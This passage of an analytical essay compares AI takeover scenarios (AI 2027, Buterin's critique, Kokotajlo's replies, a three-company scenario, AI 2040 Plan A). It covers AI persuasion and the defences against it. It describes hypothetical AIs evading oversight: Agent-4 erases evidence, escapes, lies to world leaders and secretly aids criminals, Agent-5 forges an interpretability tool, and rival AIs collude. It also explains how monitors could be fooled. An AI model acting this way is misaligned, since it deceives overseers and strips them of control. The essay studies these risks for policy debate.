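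The two sides later found a good deal to agree on. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in a statement called "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that AIs should not control critical systems, which is advice that doesn't depend on how persuasive AI becomes.

### Buterin's case for better defences

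In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He notes that it also expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that a world with such cures should also have much better protection against diseases, hackers and manipulation.

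He starts with the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone in 2030. Better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people at once by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, each would now infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI from attacking, though he doesn't claim that people would win easily. Deterrence seems especially likely to work on an AI as cautious as Consensus-1.

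Software might also become safer. An AI that finds security flaws helps attackers at first, but if everyone has one, programmers can fix the flaws before release. Buterin adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't produce secure code for vital systems, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the story assumes.

These defences work only if people want them, and Buterin worries that an AI could persuade enough people that they don't need to defend themselves and that anyone who tries is a criminal. He suggests having many separate sources of information, so that no single AI can control what everyone reads, and giving people AIs that run on their own devices and act in their interests. He mentions an app in Taiwan that checks messages on the user's phone, and imagines much more capable versions.

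A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of an analyser that was only slightly less intelligent. Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult in the time AI 2027 allows. But if a few people make the decisions that matter, it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key company staff first. He says many of them already consult several AIs.

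A personal AI adviser would help most against slanted advice, because a senator's own AI could supply the arguments that Agent-5 had left out. It would be less useful against the forged interpretability tool, because it couldn't look inside Agent-5 to check the readings. For that, OpenBrain would have to let somebody else's AI examine the model.

### Kokotajlo's replies

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) mainly replies that nobody in the race ending could build the analyser. OpenBrain thinks it has solved alignment but hasn't, so people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A smaller company might work it out in 2028, but by then Agent-5 could slow it down with regulations and distractions. DeepCent's AI might be clever enough, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders would be right not to trust it.

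Kokotajlo also imagines that in 2028 the leading AIs and their companies take over their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. Most new technology, including any defences, would then come from AIs working together against people.

The disagreement is partly about how close an honest rival would have to be. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI. He doubts this would happen, because he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take a company more than three months. Tom Davidson, who joined the discussion, thought even a six-month delay might be fine, since building factories and taking over the world would take years.

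The scenario's dates give some support both to the view that a rival AI could warn people in time and to the view that its warning would come too late. A company six months behind would have an AI comparable to the November 2027 version of Agent-5 in about May 2028. The robot factories would still be far from full production then, so people could act on a warning. But most senior officials would already trust Agent-5, which would also have improved enormously.

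Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back useful defences. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI's list left out an excellent idea from the experts, that would be suspicious.

Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list ten good ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and that the company probably wouldn't be doing any of them. But people don't agree that this proves bad intentions, so little happens. Similarly, Agent-5 could fund many defensive projects for show and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden objected that a united company would have far more influence over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted the point, explaining that he had been imagining leaders who trusted Agent-5 and a few junior employees who were afraid of it.

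So Davidson's test would be useful mainly to people who already had doubts. Most of the proposed defences have the same problem, because someone has to suspect Agent-5 before paying for a second opinion, and by 2028 most of the people with money and authority don't suspect it.

One of Kokotajlo's replies fits poorly with the claim that a typical lobbyist's skill would be enough. He gave three reasons why America wouldn't take the sensible precaution of building its armed forces to withstand a betrayal by OpenBrain's AIs: it would slow America down in the race with China, the leaders had already decided that the AIs were aligned, and the AIs were superhuman at politics and persuasion and would steer the decision. The first two reasons might be enough by themselves, but the third relies on superhuman persuasion, which the plot supposedly doesn't need.

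Eliezer Yudkowsky, the inventor of the AI Box experiment, doubted that defences would appear in time. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions caused by chatbots, and why nobody had built one before the problem arose. His question about timing is fair, but some defences sell well. Buterin points to protection from scams as a natural market, and politicians have a strong interest in not being fooled.

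Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that building a single dominant AI is not the only path forward. He also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, and predicted that he would struggle to explain who builds the analysers and when.

### What happens with three American companies

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, comes close to the test Kokotajlo proposed. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Elaris has an honest AI called Elara-3. The scenario also assumes slightly easier alignment and a more competent American government than AI 2027 does, so competition alone can't explain what goes better. AI persuasion and manipulation also play a larger part than in AI 2027.

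After the leak about Agent-4 in October 2027, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. In a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would take people months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its records and draws attention to anything suspicious Elara-3 has ever done.

The human scientists find the results ambiguous but think Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President shuts it down. The honest AI provides enough evidence to justify caution, so it doesn't have to win the argument outright. America also loses less by shutting Agent-4 down than it would in AI 2027, because it has another AI almost as good.

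China is harder to convince. Its leading AI has secretly joined forces with Agent-4, and it nudges Chinese experts into doubting the American results. Most of them remain uncertain but lean towards trusting Agent-4 over those results. China's leaders are receptive to these doubts because they already believe that America wants to dominate the world. They still freeze their stolen copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but by then it has escaped to other computers.

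Agent-4 then publishes its weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that America shut it down for refusing to serve American power. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust America even less. It offers technology that would let them keep up, promises that they can switch it off, and warns that countries without it will fall behind. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that it can help with their personal ambitions.

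America threatens sanctions, but it also sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that let inspectors check their datacentres for Agent-4, and offers them access to Elara-3. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks. As tension rises, many governments let Agent-4 control the targeting of drones and missiles.

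Agent-4 therefore wins consent even though a more honest AI is available. In its letter, which a competent diplomat could have written, Agent-4 lies about its motives but tells the truth about depending on America. Elara-3 can't easily answer the point about dependence, because a country that accepted Elara-3's help would depend on America. Agent-4 also creates some of the demand for its services by secretly helping criminal groups, then helping governments fight crime.

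The ending is still better than the race ending. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they bargain with Elara-3 instead. Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, while the other two hide the real terms from the governments that rely on them. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of the resources in space. In this story, a trustworthy rival limits what the dishonest AIs can take, but governments still trust them.

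### Safeguards in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the rules about AI advice are mainly meant to stop people from using AI against each other. The enlarged Oversight Committee has 10 to 20 members, who can all read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI, as can their staff and AI assistants. A member who asked the AI for help in removing a colleague would probably get caught.

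In the race ending, the same rule would have made Agent-5's private deals riskier, because two officials could have compared what it told each of them. But if 15 members each talked to the AI for three hours a day, they would produce 45 hours of conversation daily, far more than anyone could read. They would need an AI to search the transcripts, and if that AI were Agent-5, it could leave out anything that might expose it.

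Before the 2028 election, the Committee also agrees to give both major parties the same access to Safer-3. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this partly to idealism and partly to fear that someone would tell the public about an unfair arrangement. Equal access keeps one candidate from having a much better adviser than the other, but it doesn't protect either of them if the adviser is dishonest, since both use Safer-3.

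The more relevant safeguard is the order in which OpenBrain builds its AIs. People can read Safer-2's reasoning and have good grounds to trust it. They can't fully follow the more advanced Safer-3, but Safer-2 can, so it helps them check that Safer-3 is safe. Safer-2 is very close to Buterin's slightly weaker analyser. The example supports Kokotajlo's reply, because OpenBrain gets this trustworthy assistant only by slowing down and building it first.

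### What Plan A would change

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which unlike AI 2027 is a recommendation, tries to give everyone more time to build such assistants. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, four of whom also wrote AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively.

Compared with the race ending, the plan changes who has AI as well as how quickly it improves. Axios reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and safely. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, add that the plan would spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author wrote that many people would have access to AIs of roughly human ability for many years.

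An official in that world could get used to asking several AIs for advice before any of them was much cleverer than she was. She could learn which ones flattered her and which left things out. If she found she had trusted the wrong one, she would have time to change her mind, whereas officials in AI 2027 have only a few months.

The plan also calls for "total research transparency", which would make it harder for one company to hide warning signs like those about Agent-4 and would let outside researchers see them without waiting for a leaked memo. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the benefit as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

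More companies would not guarantee independent advice. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, a commenter called abramdemski pointed out that even hundreds of companies might train their AIs with similar methods and data. Those AIs could share the same hidden faults. Openness might make this worse if companies copied each other's mistakes, but it would also give more people a chance to notice them.

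Somebody would still have to persuade the governments to adopt the plan. One reader in the thread thought much of it was too strange to convince politicians. Its supporters would lack Agent-5's advantages, and they would be asking for a large policy change, which human lobbyists usually fail to win.
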